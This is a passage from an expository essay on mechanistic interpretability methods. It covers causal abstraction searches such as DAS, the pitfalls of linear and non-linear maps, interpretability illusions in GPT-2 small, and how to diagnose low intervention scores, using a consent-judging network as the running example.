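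Researchers usually respond by allowing only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS, testing them on new data, and comparing their scores with those of controls. The table above supports the restriction to linear maps, as do results from the largest Pythia model. In that model, the IIA of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout.

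But restricting DAS to linear swaps assumes that networks store variables in linear subspaces, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose a network stores two numbers, p and q. The sign of p records whether the story takes place in a hospital, and consent is valid if p and q have the same sign. Copying only q from one story to another transfers validity correctly only if both stories have the same setting. Copying both numbers transfers the setting too. No linear swap can transfer validity alone, so DAS would score badly even though the network stores the right variable.

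Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A linear map can miss a variable that is there, but a more flexible map can produce a false match, and we have no principle for deciding how much flexibility to allow. They are inclined to trust the linear result for Pythia but say they can't formally justify this.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that even linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable in the hypothesis. More expressive maps increase the risk. In one task, such a map could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural.

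Testing a map on new data helps if the names or scenarios in the data are new too. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, they could no longer align the untrained Pythia model with the algorithm. For the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. An experimenter studying consent should likewise hold out whole scenarios, because if she holds out only pairs, the test will include patients and surgeons from the training data.

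As controls, she can run the search on an untrained copy of the network and with a causal model she knows is false, such as the weekday rule. If either control scores nearly as well as the textbook model, the score is little evidence about how the network handles consent. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests safeguards against maps that pass because of their complexity, including giving each variable its own part of the network and intervening on several variables at once. It acknowledges that these reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

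### Interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a linear swap can create the effect it seems to discover. They call this an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

h = (x, 0, x)
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The first number, h₁, varies with the input but is *disconnected*, meaning it can't affect the output. The second, h₂, is *dormant*, meaning it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

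Suppose we use 1 as the base and 5 as the source, and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. Part of the difference in h₁ is then added to h₂. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a real network, GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John. The variable was the order of the two names. They trained one direction in the eighth layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each word separately, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Previous research had found that this MLP contributes little to the task, and at least three-quarters of its activation dimensions are disconnected.

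The table gives two measures for each location. The shift is the share of the network's preference for the right name that the swap removes, so values above 100% mean that the network prefers the wrong name on average. The other measure is how often the network's answer changed to the wrong name, as the swap was meant to make it do:

| What the swap copies | MLP: shift | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: shift | Residual stream: answers changed |
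|---|---|---|---|---|
| all activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 124% | 54.8% |
| the learned direction | 47% | 4.2% | 141% | 74.8% |
| that direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% | 128% | 63.1% |

Copying one direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than copying the whole activation, but most of that effect disappeared when the direction's disconnected part was removed. Makelov and colleagues conclude that this direction works mainly by activating a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, and they consider it a faithful representation of the order of the names.

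Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and consider these effects real facts about distributed representations. They also point out that an IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything in a network that gets about 92% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the shift because several components with a shift of this size could together change the answer. But the shift can be large even when the output barely changes. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025, yet the shift is about 50%. An experimenter relying on IIA would not have mistaken the MLP direction for a success.

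Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad check, because it rejects the correct direction in the small network. When they remove the disconnected part of the direction for h₃, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5. They get 1.8 because they don't rescale the remaining direction to unit length, which the definition of the swap requires. With rescaling, the output is 5 for both the correct direction and the illusory one, because a network with a single output has only one direction left once we remove everything disconnected. The check therefore can't tell the two directions apart in the small network, though it may still be useful in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs.

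Wu and colleagues' criticism of a further experiment is more important for tests with few stories. Makelov and colleagues trained directions to change one fact into another, using the same pair of facts for training and testing. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction overfits the pair and supports only a trivial high-level model that always returns the source's answer.

Searching for a direction with only a few hundred stories can cause a similar problem. If a hidden state has several thousand dimensions, some direction will almost always separate 400 stories into two groups, however we assign them. The search can then combine that direction with a dormant one that can change the answer. Testing on new stories can catch a direction that only fits the labels of the original stories, but it will miss the problem if the disconnected part really does track consent. The experimenter should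 therefore also compare the swap with copying the whole activation and with removing the disconnected part.

### Passing on the tested inputs only

Wu and colleagues describe a causal model with an IIA of 100% as faithful under the interventions performed. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives an example of how little this can guarantee. A model has two inputs that are always equal in the test set, but only one of them affects the output. A high-level model in which the other input is the cause still counts as a valid abstraction, even though it makes a wrong prediction when the two inputs differ.

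One reader replied that the high-level model should explicitly state the condition "x₁ = x₂". The post's author agreed that this would make the model's predictions correct, but said the model still wouldn't be a good explanation because it would identify the wrong cause. Both points seem right, but the condition helps only if the experimenter knows that the two inputs are always equal.

A researcher can test an adder on every possible input, but she can't test a network on every possible story about consent. Suppose every coerced patient in her stories protests aloud and no other patient does. A network that responds only to protests will pass a test for coercion that uses these stories, but it will treat a coerced patient who is too frightened to speak as willing.

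Some features match coercion only by chance, and adding more stories soon removes these matches. If a feature is present in each story with probability 1/2, independently of everything else, the chance that it perfectly matches coercion or its opposite across ten stories is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. Among 1,000 such features, we should expect about two perfect matches. With 40 stories, we should expect practically none.

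Adding more stories doesn't help when the coincidence comes from how people write them, as when a feature tracks a cue word. The experimenter can instead train the subspace on one subject, such as surgery, and test it on others, such as police searches and house sales. If the score falls, she should restrict her claim to surgery. She would also lose much of her evidence that the network shares the human concept, because people who can judge whether a patient consented to surgery can usually judge whether a householder consented to a search.

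### Reading a low score

A low IIA has even more possible explanations than a high one. Before looking for them, the experimenter should check that the network answers the unswapped stories as the model predicts. If it doesn't, the model is already wrong about the network's answers. If it does, at least five explanations remain:

| Possible explanation | Further test | Result that would single it out |
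|---|---|---|
| the high-level model has the wrong rule for the verdict | score rival rules at the same location | a rival scores high, and the original rule fails mainly where the two disagree |
| the variable is somewhere else | search other layers, words and groups of components | the score is high at another location on new stories, but not in an untrained network |
| the pairs are faulty | ask new raters to check the stories in the failed pairs | the score rises after their corrections, with the same model and location |
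| the network uses a different concept | take each source's value from the network's own answers | swaps succeed with the network's values but not with people's |
| the network has no such variable | train a copy of the network to use the variable, and search both | the search succeeds in the copy and fails everywhere in the original |

For example, a network may store whether the patient consented but still classify surgery without consent as acceptable in an emergency. If the experimenter's rule has no such exception, the failures will cluster in stories about emergencies, and adding the exception should remove them. She should test the new rule on fresh stories, since she chose it after seeing the failures.

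The search for another location has to include combinations of components. When Wu and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2 small, they found an IIA of about 11% in the residual stream entering the eighth layer, 48% in the output of that layer's attention heads, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. But each head scored 0% by itself, and the two most important heads together scored less than 20%. Someone who tested only individual heads would have wrongly concluded that the layer didn't compute the variable.

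If only a few stories are mislabeled, the failures will cluster around the pairs that use them as sources. The raters who check these stories mustn't know how the network answered, or they may change the labels to match its answers.

The experimenter can test whether the network's concept of consent differs from the raters' by asking the network whether the patient in each source story consented, as in the semantic program for consent. If the network counts every signature as consent, the results of swaps from a story about a patient who signed under threat will match the network's answer rather than the raters'. This test could miss a concept that the network uses when judging surgeons but not when answering a direct question about consent.

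The hardest explanation to establish is that no variable exists. Sutter and colleagues trained their networks on swaps to make them use a known algorithm, with the location of each variable fixed in advance. An experimenter could do the same with a copy of her network and the variable V. If her search can't find V in the copy, the problem is in the search or the stories. If it finds V in the copy but not in the original, the original probably doesn't store V in the same form. The original might still store V non-linearly, a possibility that *Parasite Features* also leaves open when a linear search finds only a spurious match.
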